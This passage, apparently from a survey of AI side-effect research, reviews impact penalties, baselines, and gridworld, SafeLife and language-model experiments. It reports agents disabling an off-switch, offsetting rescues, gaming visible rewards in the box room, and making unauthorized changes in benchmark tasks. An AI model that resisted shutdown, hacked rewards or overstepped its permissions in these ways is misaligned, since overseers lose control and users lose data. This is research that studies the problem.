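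Different weights may explain part of the disagreement. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 in this comparison, whereas Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the best-performing one. If that was a high weight, their agent may have spared the switch only because the goal was no longer worth reaching. None of the eight weights made the decrease-only penalties work with the initial inaction baseline, as expected if the penalty is zero.

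The result also depends on how the simulation represents shutdown. In Correction, shutdown ends the episode. Krakovna and colleagues note that the two summary functions produced no such difference in an older test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

### Preventing harm and causing it

Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change more than penalizing losses does. For example, an agent that takes a vase off a conveyor belt makes more goals attainable than if the vase had broken, so the absolute function penalizes the rescue.

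In general, the absolute function gives the same penalty for preventing an event as for causing it. This is dangerous when doing nothing would lead to an accident, because the penalty for preventing the accident grows with its severity. Suppose an agent is driving toward a bend, and the car will hit a group of bystanders unless the agent steers. Reaching the destination earns a reward of 1, and the weighted penalty is 0.1 for each bystander whose fate differs from the stepwise baseline. With five bystanders, the penalty for steering is 0.5, so the agent steers and drives on. With twenty, the penalty is 2, which exceeds the reward, so the agent does better by letting the car hit them.

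A decrease-only penalty avoids this because it does not penalize steering around the bystanders, but it still fully penalizes swerving into people who would otherwise have been safe.

One way to keep the absolute function is to treat the whole journey as a single action, so that the agent compares driving there with never setting out. But the comparison then starts at the beginning of the journey, as with the initial inaction baseline, and the penalty includes everything other people do in response to the car along the way.

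An agent can be penalized for other people's responses to its actions even when the penalty compares single actions. Suppose an agent clears a blocked road and traders then open shops along it. The agent can now do more on that road than before, and with rollouts the absolute function adds these gains to the penalty for clearing it. This gives the agent a reason to clear the road in a way that attracts fewer shops, although under the stepwise baseline it has no reason to stop the traders afterward. A decrease-only penalty would ignore the new shops unless they made some other goal harder.

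Neither function can both allow the agent to steer around the bystanders and stop it from disabling its off-switch. In both cases, the agent prevents a loss that would occur if it did nothing. People want the bystanders protected and the shutdown to go ahead, but the summary function receives only the sizes of the differences, which don't reflect that preference.

A designer can avoid relying on the summary function for both purposes. In Nayebi's ranked objective, the general impact penalty keeps the absolute difference, but a separate, higher-ranked term penalizes any change in the probability that the off-switch works. With such a term, a designer could perhaps make the general penalty decrease-only, although the agent could then gather other kinds of power without a penalty. Nayebi's off-switch term is also an absolute difference, so it would penalize an agent as much for repairing a broken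 switch as for breaking a working one.

### Good changes that earn nothing

The decrease-only function removes the penalty for a gain, but it gives the agent no reason to bring one about. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its other work, with no downside. It should obviously do so, but an impact penalty discourages it from doing so. If the penalty ignored gains, the AI would be indifferent, and the slightest effort or loss elsewhere would stop it. Lindner and colleagues accept that very good surprises may be unlikely, but think an assessment of impact penalties should still include them.

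An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* shows how harmful this indifference can be. It is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the gridworld version, an agent has to reach a goal square, and smashing a vat is irreversible but frees anyone trapped inside. The agent has a decrease-only penalty that uses random auxiliary goals and the stepwise inaction baseline.

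In one of the worlds, a vat with a person in it stands on the shortest route. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past, freeing the person, in 98.7% of the final training episodes, compared with 0.3% with the penalty. The broken vat counted as a loss, and there was no offsetting credit for freeing the person. Replacing the decrease-only function with the absolute one would not have helped, because that change can only increase the penalty.

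The researchers then added a term for the effect on the trapped person:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q_i(s^{\text{others}}, a) - Q_i(s^{\text{others}}, \varnothing)\right)$$

Here $s^{\text{others}}$ is the situation as seen from the other person's position, and the $Q_i$ are the agent's own estimates for $N$ random goals. The difference keeps its sign, so a gain for the person adds to the agent's reward and a loss reduces it. The agent can judge the person's position because it also gets stuck if it walks into a vat, and so learns that it can achieve little from there.

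With both terms, the agent freed the person in 99.8% of episodes. In a similar world where nobody was trapped, it left 99.2% of the vats intact. In another world, the direct route would have smashed an empty vat along with the occupied one, and the agent took a longer route that smashed only the occupied one.

This is an improvement, but it comes from a judgment the designers added, that it is good for other people to be able to achieve more. That judgment is safe when the only other person is trapped in a vat, but the same term would also reward an agent for helping a burglar out of a locked cell. The designers also couldn't simply apply a signed difference to the agent's own abilities, because the agent would then earn a reward for gaining power.

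### Adding values to the penalty

A wider complaint is that neither summary function distinguishes good changes from bad ones. One example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and prefers releasing a little toxic waste to releasing a larger mass of oxygen. The baseline is an idle plant that releases nothing, so both releases are changes in the same direction, and choosing whether to penalize increases or decreases cannot separate them. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan raised a similar difficulty. An agent's ordinary movements may change next year's weather, and an agent could also deliberately send a hurricane into a city. He asked what separates the two cases, other than that people care much more about one of them.

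Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer can put this information into the value-difference formula by choosing value functions that reflect how much people care about each kind of effect. For the plant, these could include a value for clean drinking water, which toxic waste would reduce and oxygen would not. But to cover side effects in general, the value functions would have to approximate the missing part of the reward well enough in every state, and the designer could get them wrong just as easily as the original reward. In the example, many of the possible reactions are unknown, so the designer would have to judge waste products that nobody has yet identified, even though an impact penalty was supposed to make listing such effects unnecessary.

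People could supply the judgments gradually instead. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns the penalty from feedback. The agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of task performance. Feedback could teach the plant's AI that oxygen is harmless, but the AI would still have to generalize to kinds of waste that nobody had judged.

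Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high impact score as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, rather than as an automatic penalty. This would suit the carbon capture, since the AI could report its discovery and get permission. It would work less well for the toxic waste. The AI chose that reaction because its waste has a small mass, so the impact score would be low and the AI might never ask.

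## What happened when the choices were tested against each other

Most of the faults described so far follow from the formulas. Between 2018 and 2020, three sets of gridworld experiments tested whether learning agents show these faults and which choice causes each one.

### Three baselines crossed with three measures

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues combined the starting-state, initial inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with the unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility measures. They ran each measure with and without discounting, except for attainable utility, which they ran only with discounting because its undiscounted values did not converge. They tried relative reachability and attainable utility with both the decrease-only and the absolute function. This gave eight versions of the penalty for each baseline, or 24 in all.

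The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. Each agent learned for 10,000 episodes, acting at random less and less often and not at all in the last 1,000. A perfect model of the room supplied the result of every no-op. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 means the desired behavior and 0 means the fault the room was built to reveal.

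Two of the rooms were the ones with the sushi and vase conveyor belts. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal square in the sushi room or taking the vase off the belt in the vase room, and it lost no points for moving. The third room came from AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of small test worlds that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. In this room, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move.

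In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the dish. Every penalty scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to take the dish or to avoid it.

In the box room, the agent scored 0 both without a penalty and with unreachability, whichever baseline was used. The agent can't restore the starting state even after pushing the box to the right, because pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore receive the maximum unreachability penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline, because a box in a corner rules out many more states than a box moved one square.

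The vase on the belt gave the most varied results. Every penalty passed with the starting-state and stepwise baselines. With the initial inaction baseline, most of them made the agent rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back.

Undiscounted relative reachability with the decrease-only function was an exception. After taking the vase off the belt, the agent could still put it back, so it could reach every state that was reachable in the baseline world. The deviation was therefore zero, and the agent had nothing to offset. Undiscounted unreachability avoided offsetting for the same reason. With discounting, taking the vase off the belt puts the states with a broken vase a few steps further away, which counts as a small loss at every step. That is enough to cause offsetting, because the agent loses no reward by moving in this room. The absolute function also causes offsetting,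 since an intact vase keeps states reachable that are unreachable in the baseline world. Discounted attainable utility with the decrease-only function avoided offsetting in some runs, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning.

### Changing one choice at a time

Turner and colleagues compared a full agent with four variants and two other agents. The full agent used attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, the absolute function, inaction rollouts and 30 random auxiliary goals. Three variants each changed one choice, using either the starting-state baseline, the initial inaction baseline or the decrease-only function. The fourth variant omitted rollouts. Of the other two agents, one used relative reachability and the other had no penalty.

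Each of these seven agents ran in five rooms. In Options, which repeats the box room, the agent should not push a crate into a corner. In Damage, a person paces, and the agent should not bump into them. In Offset, the agent should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. In Interference, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should not block it. Correction is the room with the off-switch.

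An agent earned 1 for completing its task. If it also caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score, a penalty the agent never observed. Completing the task with the side effect therefore scored −1, worse than doing nothing.

The full agent achieved the best possible outcome in all five rooms. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt but did well in the other four rooms. With the starting-state baseline, it left the vase safe but blocked the pallet. These agents differed from the full agent only in their baseline, so the results are stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated agents that the initial inaction baseline leads to offsetting and the starting-state baseline leads to interference.

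Relative reachability failed in Offset and Correction when Turner and colleagues tested it in its earlier form, with the initial inaction baseline and the decrease-only function. Their own measure also failed in Offset with that baseline and in Correction with that function, so they expected relative reachability to pass in all five rooms with the stepwise baseline and the absolute function. The 2019 results of Krakovna's group give this limited support, because relative reachability with the stepwise baseline passed in the sushi, vase and box rooms.

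### Rewards for being able to do later tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested their future task reward, with and without a baseline, against a reversibility reward, which amounts to unreachability with the starting-state baseline.

In the new version of the sushi restaurant, taking the dish requires a longer route, so an agent that interferes gives something up. The tests kept the box room and added a room with a vase on the shortest route to the goal. The last two worlds were puzzles where the agent collects coins with two or three boxes in the way, and the quickest solution leaves the boxes stuck. Each coin disappears when collected, so the task itself is irreversible.

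The table gives the average number of interferences (in the sushi restaurant) or side effects (elsewhere) per episode, over the last 1,000 episodes. Both future task columns show results for the version with a baseline.

| World | No auxiliary reward | Reversibility | Future task, exact | Future task, approximated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase on the route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
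| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Coins, two boxes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Coins, three boxes | 3 | 3 | Too large to run | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward protected the vase, because the agent could reach the goal without doing anything irreversible. It made no difference in the worlds with boxes, where the agent lost the whole reward whatever it did. Without a baseline, the future task reward made the exact agent interfere with the sushi in every episode and the approximated agent in 64% of them on average. In the other worlds, the results were the same with and without a baseline, because nothing there moves by itself and so there are no outside events to filter out.

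The approximated version, which estimates the reward with a small neural network, became less reliable as the worlds grew. On average, it left 0.22 boxes stuck out of one, 0.53 out of two and 1.04 out of three, so the share of boxes stuck rose from 22% to 35%. The share rose even though agents in the coin puzzles trained for twice as many episodes as those in the smaller rooms. The approach is promising because an ordinary agent left all three boxes stuck in the three-box puzzle, but that puzzle is still very small.

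More encouragingly for practical use, these agents got similar results whether they learned the effects of a no-op from experience or were given an exact model of it. When learning, they assumed that a no-op would change nothing wherever they had not yet tried one. In the two earlier comparisons, the planning or stepwise agents had a perfect model.

### Which combinations failed

The next table combines the three sets of results. The interference column covers the sushi and the pallet, and the offsetting column covers the vase on the belt. The last column covers the box and the crate, where a penalty has to distinguish a small irreversible change from a large one. Where two papers tested the same combination, their results agree.

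| Baseline | Deviation measure | Interference | Offsetting | Box in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Initial inaction | Unreachability, discounted | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Initial inaction | Unreachability, undiscounted | Passed | Passed | Failed |
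| Initial inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted and decrease-only | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability, other versions | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Initial inaction | Attainable utility, absolute | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Initial inaction | Attainable utility, decrease-only | Passed | Mixed | Passed |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Passed | Passed | Failed |
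| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| None | Future task reward | Failed | Not tested | Passed |
| Initial inaction | Future task reward | Passed | Not tested | Passed |

Tests in these rooms clearly distinguish the baselines, and they distinguish unreachability from the other deviation measures. They give almost no reason to choose between attainable utility and relative reachability. With the same baseline and summary function, those two measures differed only in the mixed result that the researchers attributed to incomplete learning.

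### Why the recommendations differ

The first two papers favor the stepwise baseline and the third favors initial inaction. Their experiments don't conflict, because each paper left out the kind of room where the baseline it favors does badly.

The stepwise baseline removes every reason to undo past effects. The rooms in the first two comparisons show the advantage of this but not the drawback, because none of them requires an agent to undo a delayed harm. An agent can pass them all by not causing the damage, and undoing comes up only in the room with the rescued vase, where it is wrong.

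The drawback appears in the example of the open front door and the wind, which Krakovna and colleagues analyzed theoretically but did not include in their 2020 experiments. They also did not test the stepwise baseline with the future task reward, or include the vase on the belt, where the initial inaction baseline had failed a year earlier. The case for the initial inaction baseline therefore rests on an argument that is sound but that the experiments did not test.

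If someone tested every baseline in all three environments, with a single reward for rescuing the vase on the belt, the starting-state baseline would generally fail in the sushi restaurant, initial inaction would fail on the vase belt, and stepwise inaction would fail in the house with the open door. By the formulas, however, relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline should pass in all three if it is undiscounted and penalizes only decreases in reachability. It doesn't penalize the rescue, because the agent can reverse it. It does penalize the permanent loss of the vase that the wind breaks, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

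Krakovna and colleagues listed this combination among the best performers in 2019. It does well because it never penalizes reversible actions, which is also its main drawback. They concluded that a designer who wants to penalize reversible changes too needs the stepwise baseline. The combination also failed the off-switch test.

### Weaknesses of the tests

The researchers built each room to reveal a fault they already knew about, so a pass means only that a penalty lacks that fault. Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding the faults in their rooms a "bare minimum". They warned that there might be bad incentives they hadn't considered, and the door example soon revealed one.

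Some of the rooms can show only the harm a penalty does, because an agent without one already does well there. Such an agent scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase on the belt, and Turner's agent without a penalty passed in Offset and Interference. Leaving aside the off-switch, the evidence that penalties prevent damage comes from the box, the pacing person, the vase on the route and the coin puzzles. The box room is especially important because all three papers used it.

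The choice of penalty weight is a more serious problem. In the 2019 comparison, the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty in each room and kept the one with the highest performance score. That score, which the agent never sees, reflects what the designers want, including the absence of side effects. A real designer would not have it either, because anyone who could score every side effect could put that score into the reward.

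If a penalty failed, none of the eight weights had prevented the fault, which is strong evidence against that combination. If it passed, at least one weight had worked, but the designer would still have to find it. The visible reward would be a poor guide. In the box room, for example, the agent earns slightly more reward by pushing the box into the corner, because that route is shorter.

This objection applies less to the other two comparisons. Turner and colleagues used the same weight, 0.67, for their attainable utility agents in all five rooms. They also suggested that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent did something useful. In 2020 Krakovna's group used a similar rule, keeping the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task. For the approximated agents, this meant earning at least 90% of the full task reward. A designer can observe whether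 a task gets done, so this rule would work without a hidden score. But the rule requires trial runs in a place where mistakes are harmless, and it assumes that some weight prevents the side effect and still lets the agent complete the task.

All three comparisons used small grid worlds with a handful of moving objects. Later work used SafeLife, a much larger grid game, but results from such small grids can't establish how these penalties behave where doing nothing is hard to define or where small disturbances grow.

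### Recent tests with language models

The box room has been reused to test language models, which receive it as text. Gallego (2026) gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. The models saw a reward of 45 for the route that corners the box and 43 for the safe route, but the hidden scores were 35 and 43. With a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, Claude typically cornered the box in two of three attempts and Gemini in all three.

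Gallego then added an unexplained warning whenever a step was dangerous and had the models write rules for themselves between rounds. Both models typically stopped cornering the box, and one wrote a rule correctly identifying entry into the box's square from the north as dangerous. When the models reflected on the reward alone, they cornered the box in nearly every attempt. The method works well here, but someone or something has to recognize each harm to send the warning.

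Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four other models in the same room without describing the goal or the dangers. The models' average hidden scores were 6.4 to 9.5 points below their visible ones. If the gap in an episode can be at most 10 points, as in Gallego's version, every model left the box in a bad position in at least 64% of its episodes. Both studies confirm that capable models can cause the same side effect as a simple learning agent without a penalty. The models had no impact penalty in either study, so the results don't show which baseline or deviation measure would help.

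Newer benchmarks test for side effects in realistic work. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless requests. For each request, one program checks whether the task is done and another checks for a particular harm. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and still works if it is run again. The agent's script empties the source file, which prevents a second copy but also deletes text the user never asked it to touch. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being checked for.

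Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by adjusting ordinary tasks until a weaker agent completed them harmfully, then kept the 150 best of 1,046 candidates, so these figures do not show how often such harm occurs in everyday use. But the tasks would be useful for comparing deviation measures. In the file example, the lost text survives in the merged file. A measure that counts only irreversible losses might therefore not penalize the agent, while one that compares the contents of each file would.

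*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists the changes that each request permits and counts any other change as collateral damage, apart from minor bookkeeping. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When a request was ambiguous and the model should have asked a question, the rate was 38.8%. Requiring confirmation cut the damage by 52% to 71% for three models, but they reached their goals 13 to 17 percentage points less often. An impact penalty forces the same kind of trade-off between caution and usefulness. However, the measure ignores severity, so a stray comment on a ticket counts as much as a canceled series of meetings.

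Neither benchmark compares baselines or deviation measures. The programming test by Overman and Bayati comes closer, since it varied the baseline action.

The simulated offices in *Task Success Is Not Enough* could not be used to separate all the baselines, even with a penalty added. Only the agent changes anything in them, so the starting state and the initial inaction baseline are the same. Separating them would require a benchmark where other people also make changes during the task, such as a colleague who cancels a meeting while the agent is rearranging the calendar.

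## Choosing the auxiliary goals, their number and their scale

A designer who measures attainable utility must choose which auxiliary goals the agent should stay able to pursue, how many to use, and how to convert changes in their values into units of task reward. In the gridworld comparison by Turner and colleagues, the agents had 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals.

### Where the goals come from

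The most thorough set of auxiliary goals has one goal for every state, which amounts to relative reachability and is impractical outside small worlds. In 2020, Krakovna's group made this more practical by drawing goals from a store of states the agent had already visited, so the goals reflect only the part of the world it has explored.

Turner and colleagues instead generated each goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. One such goal might give a reward of 0.9 when a crate is in one square and 0.2 when it is in the next. Nobody would want this goal for its own sake, but some states give more reward than others, and the agent can lose access to the best ones.

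In a large world, an agent can't learn to pursue a goal like this, because it hardly ever sees the same state twice. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) therefore trained a neural network to compress each of the agent's observations into a single number, which they used as the reward.

Auxiliary goals could also come from the agent's earlier tasks. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When the designer gives it a more ambitious job, the value functions from the earlier tasks become the auxiliary goals. The penalty then covers anything that affects vases, cleanliness or the widget machinery, including accidents that nobody has listed. They expected a few such goals to be enough even for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, but they did not test this. The agent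 would still not be penalized for harm unrelated to its earlier tasks, such as noise that keeps the neighbors awake.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the auxiliary goals should be the reward functions the designer might have meant, weighted by how likely each one is. This follows from a game in which the agent starts out uncertain about the true reward function and later learns it from a human. Until then, the best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue each candidate reward function afterward. The thesis acknowledges that the candidates' probabilities are also hard to specify, but suggests that existing penalties may work reasonably well without them.

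### Why random goals might be enough

Random goals could protect things people care about if the attainable values of different goals rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues give the example of someone who has gone hiking and so can't reach the airport as quickly, although hiking and flying have little to do with each other. If most goals are linked in this way, an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

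Their evidence is that five random goals were enough in the gridworlds. If the goals' values were unrelated, a designer would expect to need an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled an instruction to avoid side effects.

A hypothetical example shows how so few goals can be enough. Suppose the agent can stay in any state it reaches and there is no discounting. Then how well the agent can do on a random goal depends only on the best state it can reach for that goal. If an action cuts off a fraction *f* of the reachable states, each goal has a probability *f* of losing its best state. The probability that none of *k* random goals loses its best state is $(1-f)^k$.

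| Share of states lost | One goal | Five goals | Thirty goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Five goals would almost always detect a broken vase, which halves the number of reachable states, but they would often miss a smaller loss.

Even when random goals detect a loss, the penalty may be small. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of *N* reachable states has an average reward of $N/(N+1)$. In a room with two vases, breaking one reduces the number of reachable states from four to two and the average best reward from 0.80 to 0.67. In a room with ten vases, breaking one reduces the number of states from 1,024 to 512 but the average best reward by only about 0.001, because the next-best state is nearly as good. To keep the penalty the same, the designer would have to roughly double its weight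 for each additional vase. Discounting changes these figures, but they suggest that success with random goals in a tiny room may not carry over to a large one.

Turner's thesis tests more directly whether the protection extends to goals outside the auxiliary set. In two of the gridworlds, one agent with an attainable utility penalty and one without acted for ten steps. For each of 1,000 new random reward functions, Turner then added what each agent would have earned in those ten steps to the most it could earn afterward. In Options, where the agent can push a crate into a corner, the penalized agent did better on 78% of the reward functions. In Damage, where it can bump into a person, it did better on only 49%, and the median difference was close to zero. The thesis doesn't explain why the results differ between the two gridworlds.

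In both rooms, however, the penalized agent scored far higher on the designers' actual goal, finishing the task without the side effect, and only slightly lower on the exact opposite of that goal. The penalty therefore protected the right goal in Damage even though it made no difference to a typical random one. This result favors the method but only partly supports the explanation, since values in Damage did not all fall together.

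For changes that the agent can undo, there is a guarantee. Suppose that it can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that for every goal $r$ with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$|V_r(s) - V_r(s')| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.97, a change that takes five steps to make or undo alters the value of any such goal, including the one the designer should have written, by at most 4.7 out of a possible 33. An irreversible change is not guaranteed to affect many goals at once, so the method depends on the hypothesis for such changes.

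The hypothesis fails when an effect is too far away to matter to any goal the agent could pursue. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli call such effects an open problem. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1, once, for reaching an object 100 steps away. If the agent destroys the object, the goal's value falls by 0.67 with the gridworlds' discount factor of 0.996, but by only 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.97. If the agent could never have reached the object, the value doesn't fall at all. An agent that trades shipping contracts might similarly ruin a distant port without losing any ability of its own. Adding more goals of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of their values would change.

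A higher discount factor makes distant things count more, but it also makes values harder to learn. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors penalized the agent just for moving, because the values depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. In Options, 0.996 worked best, and performance declined as the factor approached 1.

### SafeLife

The largest test of random auxiliary goals used SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley built for studying side effects (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019). It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid contains a living or dead cell. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbors, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or spread unpredictably.

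The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, and then leaves through an exit. Green cells don't affect its reward, but their patterns are fragile. The agent can disturb a changing pattern just by approaching it, because the cells around the agent freeze.

Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the green cells with those in a copy of the world where the agent never acted. They run both worlds for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square contains a green cell. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two results, the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. A cell slightly out of place adds little to the score, while a missing cell adds a full unit. Because the comparison uses averages, two random patterns with similar densities count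 as nearly the same even if they differ in detail. The score is only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn which cells the testers care about.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple state-difference penalty, which increases with each cell that differs from its starting state. It reduced damage to still patterns but somewhat lowered performance, and at high weights the agents did nothing. Some worlds contain spawners, which keep creating new yellow cells at random. In those worlds, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners, so the starting-state baseline caused interference in this larger environment too.

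Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained their attainable utility agent in stages. For the first 100,000 steps, it acted at random and collected images of the game. They used these images to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compressed each image into one number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of that reward it could obtain after each action. In the last 3.9 million steps, it learned its real task while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual rise gave the agent time to learn the task before the penalty became large enough to favor doing nothing.

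They compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and used the standard learning algorithms PPO and DQN. Another had the plain state-difference penalty. The last had an attainable utility penalty, but its auxiliary reward was a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of the image's pixels. All the agents except DQN learned with PPO. For each task, the researchers generally used four sets of eight random levels and trained each agent several times on each set. They tuned the settings only on the first task in the table.

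The second column gives the attainable utility agent's side effects as a share of those of the PPO agent without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward compared with PPO | State-difference penalty | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than attainable utility | Weak on both measures |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Equal | Far fewer side effects, less reward | No fewer side effects than PPO |
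| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward | Slightly worse than attainable utility on both |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all | 52% of PPO's side effects, same reward as attainable utility |

The agent reduced side effects on every task without any information about green cells, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same default settings, its side effects were just over half of PPO's rather than 27.8%. Turner and colleagues note that results seem sensitive to which random levels the agents get.

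The state-difference penalty prevented side effects better on two of the three tasks without spawners. This is partly because those worlds hardly change unless the agent changes them, so the difference from the starting state is almost the same as the side-effect score. But the penalty also applied to harmless, reversible changes such as pushing a crate aside. On tasks with spawners, the agent wandered erratically and accomplished little.

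The attainable utility agent also learned faster than PPO on the first task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might guide the agent toward useful behavior as well as restrain it. But faster learning is unlikely to explain the whole drop in side effects, because Wainwright and Eckersley found that agents without a penalty became somewhat safer early in training, but further improvement at the task didn't make them any safer.

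### One goal, and why more did not help

Surprisingly, a single goal worked in a world with billions of states, while a small gridworld needed about five. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers attainable value for most goals, so almost any one goal can be used to detect the loss.

The random projection, a random sum of pixels, was clearly weaker than the learned summary on two of the four tasks, which casts doubt on the idea that almost any auxiliary goal would do. Turner and colleagues describe its performance on the task with spawners inconsistently. They first call it extremely poor, but then report that it matched the learned summary on reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects.

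The comparison also changed the penalty weight along with the goal. According to the paper's list of settings, the weight was 0.001 for the projection and rose to 0.1 for the learned summary. The two rewards have different units, so the projection's penalty was not necessarily a hundred times weaker. But the projection's poor results might reflect a badly chosen weight rather than an uninformative goal.

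Turner and colleagues then tried one, two, four and eight goals on the first task. In the gridworlds, additional goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance. But in SafeLife, the agent did poorly with more than two goals. This surprised the researchers, who did not explain it.

This result may be weak evidence about the effect of variety among goals. The main experiment used a single number as the summary, and the researchers seem to have kept this setting when they varied the number of goals. If so, each additional goal was the same summary, or a multiple of it, learned again by another network. Testing variety would require goals that reward different things. Still, several copies of one goal should not do worse than a single copy, so something else must have gone wrong.

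Longer summaries, with 4, 16 or 64 numbers, usually led to more side effects. The researchers found that goals based on them were harder to learn, so the penalty probably relied on poor estimates. But when the agent faced a new level in every episode, it could still reduce side effects substantially without losing reward by using a summary of 16 numbers. A single number was perhaps too little to describe so many different levels.

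Choosing goals the agent can learn therefore seems to matter at least as much as choosing many. Each goal also counts for less as the designer averages over more of them, just as one broken vase barely counted in a warehouse of a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein avoided this in an early proposal that used the largest change across a set of utility functions. With a maximum, each additional goal can only make the agent more cautious, and one overly sensitive goal may stop it from acting at all.

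### Putting the penalty on a scale

Auxiliary goals have no natural units. With a discount factor of 0.996, a goal that pays up to 1 per step can be worth up to 250, while the task might pay 1 once. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues therefore divided the total change by the total value attainable after doing nothing:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

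If an action lowers every attainable value by a tenth, the fraction is 0.1, whatever units the goals use.

This scaling explains why the agent has no reason to finish its task when $\lambda$ is above 1. Ending the episode reduces every $Q_i(s,a)$ to zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent receives $1-\lambda$ for finishing. The threshold is the same for every random set of auxiliary goals and in every room where reaching the goal ends the episode, so the designer can start searching for a suitable $\lambda$ there.

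If the designer doubles all the auxiliary rewards, the top and bottom of the fraction double and the penalty stays the same. Adding a constant to the rewards changes the penalty. Suppose a goal is worth 125 if the agent does nothing and 100 if it acts. The fraction is then 25/125, or 0.2. If adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 250 to both values, the fraction falls to 25/375, or about 0.07, even though the agent would pursue the goal in the same way.

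Turner and colleagues offer another scale that avoids this problem. The designer divides the penalty by the penalty for some mild action. They prove that the result doesn't depend on the units or starting point of the auxiliary rewards. Constants cancel because the numerator and denominator contain only differences. However, the mild action must have some impact in every state, or the designer would be dividing by zero. The weight λ also has to scale with the task reward, so a designer who multiplies the task reward by ten has to multiply λ by ten to keep the same behavior.

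The SafeLife agents used no such scale. Their penalty averaged the changes over the auxiliary goals, so the right weight depended on the range of numbers the autoencoder produced. A final weight of 0.1 worked, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. A designer with a new autoencoder would have to search for the right weight again.

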